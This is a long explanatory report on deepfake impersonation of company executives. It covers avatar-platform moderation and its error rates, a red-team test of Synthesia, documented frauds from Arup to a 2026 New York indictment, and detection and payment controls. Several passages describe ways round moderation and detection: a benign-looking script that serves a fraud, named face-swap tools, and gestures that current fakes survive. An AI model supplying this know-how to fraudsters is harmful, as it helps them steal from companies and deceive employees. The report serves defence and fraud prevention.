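Synthesia can block a script before it becomes a video, so there is nothing to copy. Social networks usually judge a video after somebody has posted it, often only after a viewer complains, and by then people may have copied it. Voica's 2025 article calls Synthesia the only AI video platform with rigorous moderation before generation. That is a strong claim, since HeyGen's policy also allows the company to prevent generation, although HeyGen says less about how thoroughly it checks.

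A social network has better evidence than an avatar platform of how people use a video. YouTube, for example, can see the title, the channel's other uploads and the complaints. CeMAS noticed signs of coordination by comparing many channels, and a moderator reading one script at a time would probably have missed them. Synthesia's web searches recover some of this information, and D-ID promises random audits of original and generated material where the law and its technology allow. But neither company can follow a file that a customer downloads and sends privately. If the finance chief's company finds a fake video of her online, it should report the video to the website hosting it and to any avatar platform it suspects.

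### How often moderation gets it wrong

Bad videos, like impostors in face matching, are so rare that even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose customers make 1,000,000 videos, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are bad, and the filter catches 95% of the bad videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 950 bad videos and 9,990 good ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right, and it misses 50 bad videos.

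If a moderator needs three minutes for each flag, checking all 10,940 flagged videos takes 547 hours. The platform could loosen the filter so that it wrongly flags only 0.5% of good videos, which would delay 4,995 fewer of them. But if the looser filter caught only 90% of the bad videos, another 50 would get through.

Synthesia has started to move in this direction. In his April 2026 statement, Voica said the company had deliberately made its first automated filters strict and that they had blocked some legitimate videos. It now aims to reduce false positives, meaning good videos that the system wrongly flags, while still detecting problems early. He gave no target or error rate, but Synthesia does publish yearly totals:

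| Synthesia's moderation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that software checked | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Items that software removed | 314,403 (4.8%) | 841,957 (7.3%) |
| Items that people checked | 792,586 | 382,792 or 441,086 |
| Items that people removed | 138,692 (17.5%) | 70,272 (16% or 18%) |
| Appeals | More than 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Successful appeals | 21.5% | About 31% |

Voica's June 2026 article gives both totals for human review in 2025 without explaining the difference. By either total, moderators removed fewer than one in five of the items they checked. Most of those items were acceptable, as in the example, although software had already removed many of the obvious violations.

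The 31% success rate for appeals doesn't show what share of all rejections were wrong, because customers made only about one appeal for every 73 removals in 2025, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. On the other hand, free users can't appeal, and many customers probably just rewrite the sentence. The rise from 21.5% could mean that the filters made more mistakes or that customers chose their appeals more carefully. These figures end before the April 2026 changes, so they don't show whether the changes helped.

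HeyGen's moderation policy, D-ID's pledge and Microsoft's code contain no figures for blocked videos, appeals or filter errors. Synthesia does publish totals, which is welcome, but they don't include the number of harmful videos that got through.

One red-team test gives a rough idea of how often attempts to make harmful videos succeed. In October 2024, 30 testers took part in an exercise that NIST ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to Synthesia's own account, they made more than 75 attempts, and only one produced a harmful video, which made misleading claims about sunlight and cancer. If those attempts were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

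The testers also made more than 40 attempts to create avatars, some of them legitimate, and Synthesia says it blocked every attempt to copy someone without consent. Its examples include stock footage in place of webcam video and a clip taken from YouTube. Both are easier to detect than a live face swap, which Synthesia doesn't mention in its account. The organisers never published the official results, reportedly for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

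In the most recent comparison, the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF tested several AI video tools in 2026 for a programme about scams. Voica reports that Synthesia blocked deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and cryptocurrency scams, and that several other platforms produced all of them. He doesn't name those platforms or say how many attempts RTBF made. The Next Web (2026) called the result valuable validation for Synthesia but left open whether its system would remain effective as the company grows.

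### When a harmless script serves a fraud

A fraudster can also avoid the filter by writing a script that breaks no visible rule. For example, the finance chief's avatar might say, "Hello, it's Anna. Thanks for helping with this. Daniel will send you the details this afternoon, and please keep it between us until Friday's announcement."

A ​video message that a real finance chief could send before an acquisition can also help a criminal steal money, if the criminal sends it to an accounts clerk and follows it with an email containing bank details. The platform never sees the email. Blocking words such as "payment" or "confidential" would stop many ordinary finance videos, and the criminal could leave those words out because the video only has to convince the clerk that the finance chief is involved.

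Investment scams can use unremarkable scripts. If a presenter gives his name, says he is the chief executive and welcomes viewers to a new trading platform, a filter may not recognise any of it as false. A moderator would have to look up the company and the man, which takes much longer than reading the script.

In its AI governance practices, Synthesia calls itself "a passive service provider" because customers write the scripts and distribute the videos. "Passive" is an odd word because Synthesia checks every script, but the customer does know much more about who will receive a video and why. For executives' avatars, a platform could ask the depicted person to confirm each script before it generates the video. This would stop a colleague or a thief with a stolen password from using the finance chief's genuine avatar, but not an impostor who had passed the consent check in her place, because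 the platform would send the request to him.

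## What happened in the documented frauds that used fake executives?

Executive impersonation fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's leaders to obtain a payment or access, can work without a deepfake. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) lists earlier scams that cost the Italian gambling company Sisal €5.5 million and the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million. It presents a cloned voice as the new element in a much larger fraud at the bank Fideuram in February 2026. Since criminals could already take millions without a synthetic face or voice, how much the fake contributed should be assessed in each case.

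### Arup, January 2024

The best-known case happened in Hong Kong. The police didn't name the company, but *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) identifies it as Arup, a professional services firm based in London. The official account is in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer from the secretary for security to a legislator in June 2024.

The fraud began with a phishing email in which somebody posing as the chief financial officer of the UK head office invited an employee in Hong Kong to a group video conference about confidential transactions. According to Chen and Hu, the employee had doubts that faded when he saw the chief financial officer and several colleagues on the screen. The fraudster then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions through a messaging app.

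The employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts, and the company lost about HK$200 million ($26 million). The news site HKFP reported 15 transfers, an average of about HK$13 million each. About a week later, he discovered that he had been the only real employee on the call. The police received a report on January 29.

The police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded public video and audio of the chief financial officer, used it to make a recording and played that recording in the meeting. According to the Hong Kong Government, there was "no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". A senior officer had told reporters the same thing in February, and said that the source material came from YouTube. Even so, people often retell the case as a live conversation with deepfakes of the employee's colleagues.

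The fraud was therefore technically easier than the popular version suggests. Playing a recording is simpler than running a live deepfake, in which software has to replace the impostor's face while he listens, hesitates and answers questions. The fraudsters could write the script in advance and discard clumsy takes, much as a communications team does with an approved avatar. The switch to a messaging app also makes sense, because an impostor can answer questions there in text, without a fake face or voice. An employee at a confidential briefing by senior managers may not find it strange that he is expected to listen.

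Some details remain uncertain. The police were still investigating when the government gave its account. The government mentioned only the chief financial officer's voice and footage, whereas the police officer quoted by HKFP said that everyone on the call except the victim was an impostor. Both could be right, since faking a colleague who stays silent in a meeting requires no voice and perhaps little more than an old video clip.

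### A second Hong Kong case, May 2024

Four months later, criminals used a similar method on a multinational trading company. On May 20, 2024, an employee received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer of the UK head office. The two then spoke by video conference for nearly 30 minutes, and the fake executive told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million (about $500,000) to a local account.

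The police believed that the suspect had altered public videos with deepfake software and played the result during the call. The Hong Kong Government doesn't say whether the employee asked any questions in those 30 minutes. If so, the fraudster must have had some way to respond, perhaps in a chat window or by speaking over the video. The case is useful to consider alongside Arup because the loss was small enough that it might never have made the news on its own.

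### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The sender asked for urgent help with a foreign deal and said that for technical reasons the money had to pass through Fideuram's treasury. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) points out that the request was believable because the two banks belong to the same group and a sum near €100 million was normal for such a deal.

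Molesini then took a phone call from a man who sounded like the managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, an international law firm. Molesini knew the lawyer and recognised his voice. The real lawyer knew nothing about the call. Emails that seemed to come from the firm then gave details of the companies and accounts that were to receive the money. On the chairman's instructions, Fideuram's finance director sent about €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

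In the fraud described in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the fake chief executive only sent a text message. The only synthetic voice was that of the lawyer who confirmed the request, and nobody reported a video. The case is easy to misdescribe because the article opens by saying that fraudsters used AI to impersonate senior executives. The fraudsters put their technical effort into the lawyer, perhaps because a busy chief executive can plausibly send a short message and leave the details to somebody else.

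Unusually, the order to the finance director came from the real chairman, Molesini, who believed the deal was genuine. If the finance director had called him to check, Molesini would have confirmed the order. At Arup, by contrast, a call to the real chief financial officer would have ended the fraud.

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had left. The bank then contacted other banks and authorities abroad. One Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million and sent it back, and prosecutors in Milan, working with colleagues in Lisbon, found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank.

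The reports leave the remaining loss uncertain. Reuters' sources said roughly €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million total unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports €59 million recovered and €36 million missing, which accounts for the full total. The €53 million looks like the sum of €40 million from China and €13 million from Portugal, but the Chinese amount was "more than" €40 million. If it was about €46 million, all the figures fit. If it was closer to €40 million, and nobody recovered money elsewhere, the missing sum is nearer €42 million. il Giornale's earlier article says at least €36 million is missing.

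The "recovered" money includes the share the Chinese bank returned and the money in Portugal, which a Milan judge ordered seized. The criminals cannot reach the seized money, but the defrauded bank may have to wait for it. The criminals had already converted the missing €36 million into cryptocurrency.

Molesini resigned on March 12, and the official statement cited personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Prosecutors are investigating one suspect, whom il Giornale describes as a 48-year-old Israeli citizen. They are also looking into two other frauds that used cloned voices. In May 2026 a manager at another bank allegedly authorised payments of about €24 million, and a smaller institution lost about €2 million. The authorities have recovered part of the money in both cases. They have found no link between the three frauds so far.

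### The New York indictment, November 2026

In November 2026, US prosecutors described a scheme that closely resembles the Fideuram fraud. They accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of helping to take about $129 million from companies by using AI to imitate chief executives and lawyers. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in Britain between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

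The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Prosecutors say the group typically chose people in accounting departments who could approve large payments, and emailed them in the chief executive's name to ask for help with a confidential deal. In a follow-up phone or video call, the group used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes the face. The fake chief executive then referred the employee to another member of the group, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and eventually explained where to send the money.

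Brinsa, who quotes the indictment at length in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, notes that the group generally used the identities of real lawyers, often from the world's 50 largest firms, so an employee who looked one up would find a real person. Prosecutors say that Soall, who mainly played lawyers from the United Kingdom, worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". In the script, the lawyer explained that secrecy was a legal matter because the company in the deal was listed on a stock exchange. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was to say that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet".

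That answer discouraged the employee from talking to colleagues, which was probably as important as any imitation. It also didn't need AI, because most employees have never heard the voice of a partner at a London law firm, so a confident man with a script is enough. At Fideuram the victim knew the lawyer personally, so the fraudsters needed a convincing copy of his voice.

It is hard to tell how much of the New York scheme relied on AI. In their press release, prosecutors allege that the group imitated the voices or images of both executives and lawyers, but they don't explain how or name the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The release calls the technology "super intelligence", while the indictment calls it artificial intelligence. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes that the men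 used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. The handwritten script suggests that Soall may have made at least some of those calls without AI.

#### A payment that didn't go through

One of the alleged targets was a large New York investment firm. On October 8, 2024, an employee there received an email in the chief executive's name through an electronic signature service, with a confidentiality agreement attached and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The deceived employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment.

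According to Brinsa, the indictment contains no explanation of what prompted the department to act. Somebody may have noticed an unfamiliar account, or the amount may have triggered a routine check. It is also unclear whether this employee heard or saw an imitation of the chief executive. The employee was deceived either way, but the payment failed because another part of the firm could still hold it. The following month, the same method allegedly cost a Rhode Island bank about $2.68 million.

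#### Where the $129 million comes from

Prosecutors have given exact losses for six victims:

| Alleged victim | Loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

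These add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The press release doesn't itemise the other $97 million. It gives the total as "more than $100 million" in one place and more than $129 million in another. The two figures are consistent, but they explain why news reports differ. The release has no information on whether the authorities have recovered any of the money.

The six companies lost an average of $5.3 million each. If the others lost similar amounts, the group had about 24 victims in total. Prosecutors say it targeted thousands of companies. Even if that means only 2,000, the scheme failed with nearly 99% of them. The estimate is rough because prosecutors may have listed unusually large losses and many targets may have received only an email. But it suggests that most companies ignored or stopped the approach, and that the scheme could still be very profitable.

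### Singapore, WPP and Ferrari

Singapore's police described a similar fraud from March 2025. The finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer. The director then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief executive and other managers, and transferred about $499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and raised the alarm. The authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and secured the first payment.

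The second request exposed this fraud. A criminal who has just received half a million dollars has good reason to ask for more quickly, before anyone notices. But a repeated request does not always make the victim stop, since the employee at Arup made 15 transfers before he discovered the fraud.

Two attempts in 2024 failed before any money moved. The Guardian reported in May that fraudsters had set up a WhatsApp account with a photo of Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising group WPP, and arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of a WPP agency. They used a voice clone of another senior executive along with YouTube footage, and impersonated Read in the chat window. They wanted the agency head to set up a new business so they could obtain money and personal details. Only the voice was clearly synthetic. Genuine YouTube footage can still mislead if a fraudster plays it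 as though it were live.

In July, Bloomberg reported an attempted fraud at Ferrari. An executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, sent in the name of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and then a phone call in a good imitation of Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Because the imitation took place in a live conversation, the executive could ask a question whose answer was not in any public recording.

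### The cases side by side

The amounts below are what the victims sent or nearly sent, along with any recoveries reported by the authorities or the press. The New York entries are allegations.

| Case | Channel | Synthetic element | Money | What failed or worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | Email, group video call, messaging app | Recorded video and voice | About HK$200 million lost | The call removed the employee's doubts |
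| Trading company in Hong Kong, May 2024 | WhatsApp, video call | Altered video, played during the call | Nearly HK$4 million lost | The employee followed the instruction |
| WPP, reported May 2024 | WhatsApp, Teams meeting, chat | Cloned voice, alongside YouTube footage | None lost | The agency head didn't comply |
| Ferrari, reported July 2024 | WhatsApp, phone call | Voice imitation in a live call | None lost | A personal question ended the call |
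| New York investment firm, October 2024 | Email through a signature service, fake lawyer | Unclear for this target | $2.85 million authorised, none lost | The operations department held the payment |
| Other New York victims, 2024 to 2026 | Email, phone or video call, fake lawyer | Voice, sometimes face | About $129 million lost | Employees with authority sent the money |
| Singapore, March 2025 | WhatsApp, video call | Several deepfaked managers | About $499,000 sent, then secured | A second request aroused suspicion |
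| Fideuram, February 2026 | WhatsApp, phone call, email | Cloned voice of a lawyer | About €95 million sent, at least €36 million missing | Controls reacted after the transfers, and foreign banks blocked part |

In every case, the victim first received a text message or email, and the fake face or voice mainly supported a request the victim had already read. In the two largest frauds with a known sequence, Arup and Fideuram, the fraudsters also sent payment details in writing. The fake audio or video could therefore be short and contain no account numbers, like the harmless-looking scripts that content moderation would probably allow. Police and prosecutors have not said publicly whether any of these criminals used a commercial avatar platform.

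These frauds also did not always use video. At Ferrari and Fideuram the fraudsters imitated only a voice, and prosecutors say the New York group used the chief executive's image only some of the time. Restricting who can make a video avatar of a finance chief does not prevent a phone call that imitates her voice.

### How many such frauds are there?

Nobody has a reliable count of these frauds, and the figures for Hong Kong conflict. The official account of the Arup case comes from the government's reply to a legislator, who had asked about a study that found deepfake scams in Hong Kong had risen tenfold in a year. The government said the police had received three deepfake cases between the start of 2023 and May 31, 2024. Only one was from the first quarter of 2024, the period in which the study had found the increase.

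The tenfold figure came from Sumsub, according to Chen and Hu. Sumsub sells identity verification, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though its figure may still be right. Sumsub and the police probably count different things. An identity verification company sees people submit fake faces to open accounts, and may count every attempt its software flags. The police count frauds that people report or officers uncover. A blocked attempt to open an account in a false name could appear in Sumsub's figures and never reach the police.

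A growth rate also means little without a starting number. A rise from one case to ten and a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 are both tenfold, but only the second would suggest a widespread problem. Chen and Hu mention a global growth rate of "2.5 times" and, a few lines later, a year-on-year increase of more than 245%. If both describe the same finding, one of them is misleading, because a 245% increase makes a number almost three and a half times as large.

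#### What counts as an incident

Only two of the three police cases were frauds with fake executives. In the other, a syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. Chen and Hu call this "almost identical" to the fake meeting at the trading company, although it deceived lenders and involved no fake executive. The police separately counted 21 deepfake videos impersonating officials or celebrities, and had received no reports of direct financial losses from them. Hong Kong therefore had two incidents if only frauds with fake executives count, three if the loan case is included, and 24 if the videos are included as well.

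The average also depends heavily on a single case. The three cases involved about HK$204 million altogether, or HK$68 million on average, but Arup accounts for 98% of the total. The middle case by amount involved about HK$4 million. A company that uses the average to estimate its own risk would be basing that estimate almost entirely on Arup.

Totals also depend on when somebody counts the money. Fideuram sent €95 million abroad, but Il Post's headline puts the fraud at €36 million, the amount still missing. The Singapore company's loss would be $499,000 or nothing, depending on when it was counted. The $2.85 million in New York would count as attempted fraud but not as a loss.

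Adding totals from different sources can count the same money twice. The Fideuram fraud, for example, took place in the last month of the alleged New York scheme and used a similar method. The $129 million New York total can't include all of Fideuram's €95 million, which was worth about $108 million, because prosecutors left only $97 million of that total unitemised. Nobody has publicly linked the two cases, and the age given for the Milan suspect doesn't match any of the three men charged in New York. But most public totals don't list their cases in enough detail to check for this kind of overlap.

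#### Was the voice really synthetic?

Reports often assume that a convincing impostor used AI. At Fideuram, the public evidence for this is that Molesini recognised the voice of a man who had not called him, and that sources familiar with the case attribute this to AI. The sources may well be right, and investigators may have a recording or other unpublished evidence. A talented mimic on a poor phone line is also possible, though less likely to fool someone who knows the lawyer well.

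It is less clear whether fraudsters used a cloned voice to deceive Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter Milan. In 2025 a caller posing as Italy's defence minister persuaded him to send nearly €1 million, supposedly to free hostages in the Middle East. The authorities later recovered almost all of it. Reuters says the fraudsters used AI to mimic the minister's voice. il Giornale includes the case among the precedents for the Fideuram fraud but presents the cloned voice at Fideuram as an advance on them, which suggests that the earlier frauds did not use one. Lists of deepfake frauds would therefore probably differ on whether to include Moratti's case.

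The evidence is better for Arup, because the police identified the kind of source footage and explained how the fraudsters used it. If the New York case goes to trial, prosecutors will have to support their allegations, and their evidence may show which calls involved AI and which relied on a human voice.

Several groups have reasons to emphasise the role of AI in these frauds. Security companies can sell a defence against it, victims may find it less embarrassing to have trusted a perfect copy than an ordinary liar, and journalists get a better headline from a deepfake than from a forged email. Surveys that ask managers whether they have faced a deepfake are also unreliable, since someone who hung up on a suspicious caller usually can't know how the caller produced the voice. These surveys measure suspected deepfakes rather than confirmed ones.

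Other errors make the counts too low. A newspaper revealed the Fideuram fraud seven months after it happened, and the bank declined to comment. The two other Milan cases became public a day later. The victims in the New York case are identified only by industry and location, and the bank in Rhode Island had lost its money two years before the indictment became public. Companies that lose money this way have little reason to announce it, particularly if they hope to recover part of it quietly. If more of them start to report these frauds, the counts will rise even if the number of frauds does not.

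## How can a company stop a fake executive on a call?

A company can stop most of these frauds by never letting a call alone authorise a payment. If an employee has to ring the executive back on a number the company already holds, the quality of the fake matters much less. Spotting the fake during the call is less reliable, because people often mistake synthetic faces and voices for real ones, and detection software is less accurate on fakes made with tools it wasn't trained on.

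### Where the fakes come from

Police and prosecutors have not publicly named the tool used in any of the frauds in Hong Kong, Singapore, Milan or New York. The fraudsters could have used a commercial avatar platform, a voice cloning service, free software or a service sold to criminals.

The fraudsters could have used an avatar platform to produce a recording like the one at Arup if they had got past its consent check, but they had easier options. Consumer Reports cloned a voice without permission at four of the six services it tried, and free programs can swap a face on a live webcam feed. Firc and colleagues used two of these programs in their experiment. DeepFaceLive needs a model of the person being imitated, and users can download ready-made models of public figures. FaceFusion works from photos, and the researchers gave it four of each person. Nobody is likely to have published a model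 of a medium-sized company's finance chief, but four photos of her are easy to find.

After the fraud at Arup, the company's chief information officer tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. He said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* that it took him about 45 minutes and the result wasn't particularly convincing. A practised criminal with better software would presumably make a more convincing one.

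Some criminals buy face-swapping software that comes with technical support. The best-documented example is Haotian AI, a Chinese program that changes the user's face during WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams calls. A reporter obtained a copy for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* and ran it on a gaming laptop. The investigation linked the program to scam compounds in South East Asia and found that it had earned its makers more than $4 million, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. It also concluded that Haotian probably builds on open-source tools, so customers are mainly paying for the support. WIRED reported in *The ultra realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams* (2025) that United Nations officials had identified more than 10 face-swapping tools that criminals in the region may be using.

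A criminal who uses FaceFusion or Haotian never goes through a platform's consent check. Nobody has identified the tools used in the known frauds, so nobody knows how many of those frauds, if any, stricter checks would have prevented. The checks still protect people from misuse of the platforms, but a company can't rely on them to keep a fake finance chief out of a meeting.

### Whether people can tell

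*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study so far, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. The players recognised 71.2% of synthetic voices, about the same as in a similar study in 2021. But they accepted only 64.1% of genuine voices, down from 72.7%. Synthetic voices from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and players recognised 61.3% of them.

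People have therefore become more suspicious of real speech without getting better at catching fakes. At the rate in the study, a clerk who took 20 genuine calls from executives in a month would suspect about seven of them of being fake. But the players in the study knew that many of the clips were fake, and an employee at work has no such warning, so in practice the clerk would doubt far fewer genuine calls and would probably miss more of the fakes.

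Fraudsters need a voice that sounds like a particular person, and voice clones do this well. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

The signs that people listen for are also easy to fake. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played the opening seconds of scam calls to 22 people, who judged only 37.5% of the clips correctly. That is worse than guessing, but the clips came from two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so one odd voice could have shifted the result a lot. Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which is the more useful finding. The researchers had scripted the same "ums" for the synthetic and human voices, and a fraudster can do that too.

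Results for video are similar. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) recognised 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and were equally confident about both kinds. An employee who is sure they saw the finance chief on a call may therefore be wrong.

Fakes from newer video generators are harder to spot. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on silent five-second clips of a single person speaking. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes. The paper describes this as near chance, which slightly understates their ability, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake. But they recognised only 25.2% of the fakes from LTX 2.3, a generator that started from a frame of genuine video, so they were about as suspicious of those fakes as of real footage. A fraudster with one good picture of the finance chief could use the same method for a short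 recorded message, but not for a live conversation, because the generator took about three minutes on an expensive graphics processor to make each clip.

The viewers did better with older face swaps made with FaceFusion, and 69.1% of their 188 answers about these clips were correct. But they still missed the fake in almost a third of their answers, even though they were looking for fakes.

All these participants judged strangers or public figures. A colleague who talks to the finance chief every day should do better, but familiarity is not always enough. Fideuram's chairman knew the lawyer personally and still believed the fake voice.

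Training staff to recognize synthetic voices doesn't look promising. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't make them better at detecting it. Accuracy in Müller and Choong's game rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15, though some of that increase may be because weaker players quit. A company would do better to use the training time to teach staff when to hang up and whom to call.

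### Whether software can tell

Detection software can do much better than people at spotting familiar types of fakes. The detector in Müller and Choong's study judged 94.5% of voice clips correctly, but its accuracy was about 84% for two newer types of voice generator. One of the researchers also works for Resemble AI, the voice cloning company, and the detector was their own.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on the same 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Each detector's score is again the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so guessing would score 0.5. The nine scored between 0.756 and 0.943 on an established set of face swaps and animated faces, but between 0.440 and 0.697 on the new clips.

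Newer training data partly solved this problem. After retraining on clips from one newer generator, the best detector scored at least 0.931 on three of the four commercial generators tested, but it stayed at about 0.7 on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on a different generator's clips made the average slightly worse. A company that buys detection software should therefore ask when the supplier last updated it and which live face-swapping tools the supplier has tested it against.

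Commercial detectors have also fallen short outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) describes those results as markedly lower than the suppliers' marketing claims. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. But the same literature also reports that lowering the picture quality defeats most open-source detectors, and weak connections often lower the quality of video calls.

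Few researchers have tested detection on live fakes. In the experiment by Firc and colleagues, software distinguished live face swaps from real people almost perfectly after analysing several of their actions. However, the six volunteers sat 50 to 70 centimetres from the camera in daylight, and many executives join calls with a poorer picture. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) proposes a different method for calls between two people. The software uses information about what the other person's screen is displaying and estimates where on it the face in the video appears to be looking. This is a clever use of information that only a live call provides, but it is an early proposal, and a real finance chief with two monitors may also look away from the call.

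An alert from deepfake detection software is a good reason to end a call and ring back, but a clerk shouldn't pay just because there was no alert.

### Checks during the call

*[AI Scams] What you see or hear may not be real!* (Chin, 2025) lists several tests that the Hong Kong police recommend and that need no software. An employee can ask the caller to make particular gestures, switch to another language or give a code word agreed in advance.

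A recording can't follow an instruction, so asking the supposed chief financial officer at Arup to raise a hand would probably have exposed the fraud. A live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, and current tools can handle more movements than older advice assumes. On a Teams call, 404 Media's deepfake stayed intact while the user pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. According to chongluadao.vn, a Vietnamese anti-scam site, Haotian's promotional clips show a fake actress covering one eye and swiping a hand across her face. The site also says many other tools fail as soon as the user touches their face.

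Asking a caller to cover their face has become a poor test, and in the experiment by Firc and colleagues it even helped FaceFusion's fakes evade detection. Asking the caller to turn their head worked better, but the experiment tested a software detector, not a nervous employee looking at a small video window. If the face visibly glitches, the employee should hang up. If it doesn't, the employee knows only that the caller isn't a simple recording.

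**Languages and questions.** Switching language tests what the caller knows, so more realistic video doesn't help an impostor. It works only if the real executive speaks a language that the impostor doesn't. The question about a book recommendation at Ferrari also tested the caller's knowledge. An employee should avoid questions whose answers are in interviews or on social media, such as where the finance chief went to university.

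**Code words.** A code word works equally well against a recording, a live face swap and a human mimic. The finance chief and her team should agree on it in person and keep it out of email, since a criminal who has broken into her mailbox could search for it. They should also change it after using it on a call that turns out to be suspicious. The main weakness is that a clerk may hesitate to demand the word from a senior executive who sounds busy. The finance chief can help by asking for it herself when she calls, so that nobody finds the request insulting.

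**Signed-in accounts.** Meeting software often lets a guest type any name and upload any picture, whereas a participant who signs in with a company account has shown that they control that account. If a company requires staff to sign in to confidential meetings and makes outsiders wait for admission, a stranger who calls himself "CFO" will appear as a guest. A criminal can defeat this check with a stolen account. He can also avoid it by moving the conversation to WhatsApp, as several of the fraudsters did. The guest label also can't show whether an outside lawyer is real, because a real one would be a guest too.

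**Identity verification in the meeting.** A company can also require participants to verify their identity before they join. They can do this by approving a request on a phone or security key that the company registered earlier, which doesn't depend on their appearance. Another option is a face scan, which is compared with a stored picture or identity document. An impostor can inject a fake video into the scan, just as with a platform's consent check, so the registered device is the better choice for internal meetings.

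| Check | Against a recording | Against a live face swap with a cloned voice | How a fraudster might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a movement | Strong | Weak with the best current tools | Use better software or blame the connection |
| Switch language or ask a personal question | Strong | Useful if the impostor lacks the knowledge | Research the executive |
| Ask for a code word | Strong | Strong | Steal the word, or pressure the employee to skip it |
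| Require a company account | Strong against outsiders | Strong against outsiders | Steal an account or move to another app |
| Confirm on a registered device | Strong | Strong | Steal the device or trick its owner into approving |
| Hang up and ring a known number | Strong | Strong | Supply a false number or forbid the call |

### Controls on the payment

Companies have lost money to fake executives in frauds that involved no video. The controls that work against those frauds also work when the impostor has a convincing face, because they apply to the payment regardless of what persuaded the employee to request it.

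The simplest safeguard is a callback. The employee ends the call and phones the person who supposedly gave the order, using a number from the staff directory. Pressing "return call" or using a number from the message is not a safe substitute, because it may lead back to the fraudster. For very large sums, the company should also confirm the order through a second channel or in person, in case a criminal has taken over the executive's phone number.

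When a payment needs two approvers, one employee enters it and another has to release it. The second approver adds protection only by checking something independently. If they release the payment because the clerk says the finance chief confirmed it, the company is still relying on the clerk's check alone.

Changes to payee details also need a callback. A fraudster may pose as an existing supplier with a new bank account, so the employee should phone the supplier on the number that was on file before the request arrived. In a supposed acquisition, the payee is usually new and has no earlier number on file. The person adding the payee should instead see a contract or a record of an approved purchase, obtained from a department that wasn't on the original call.

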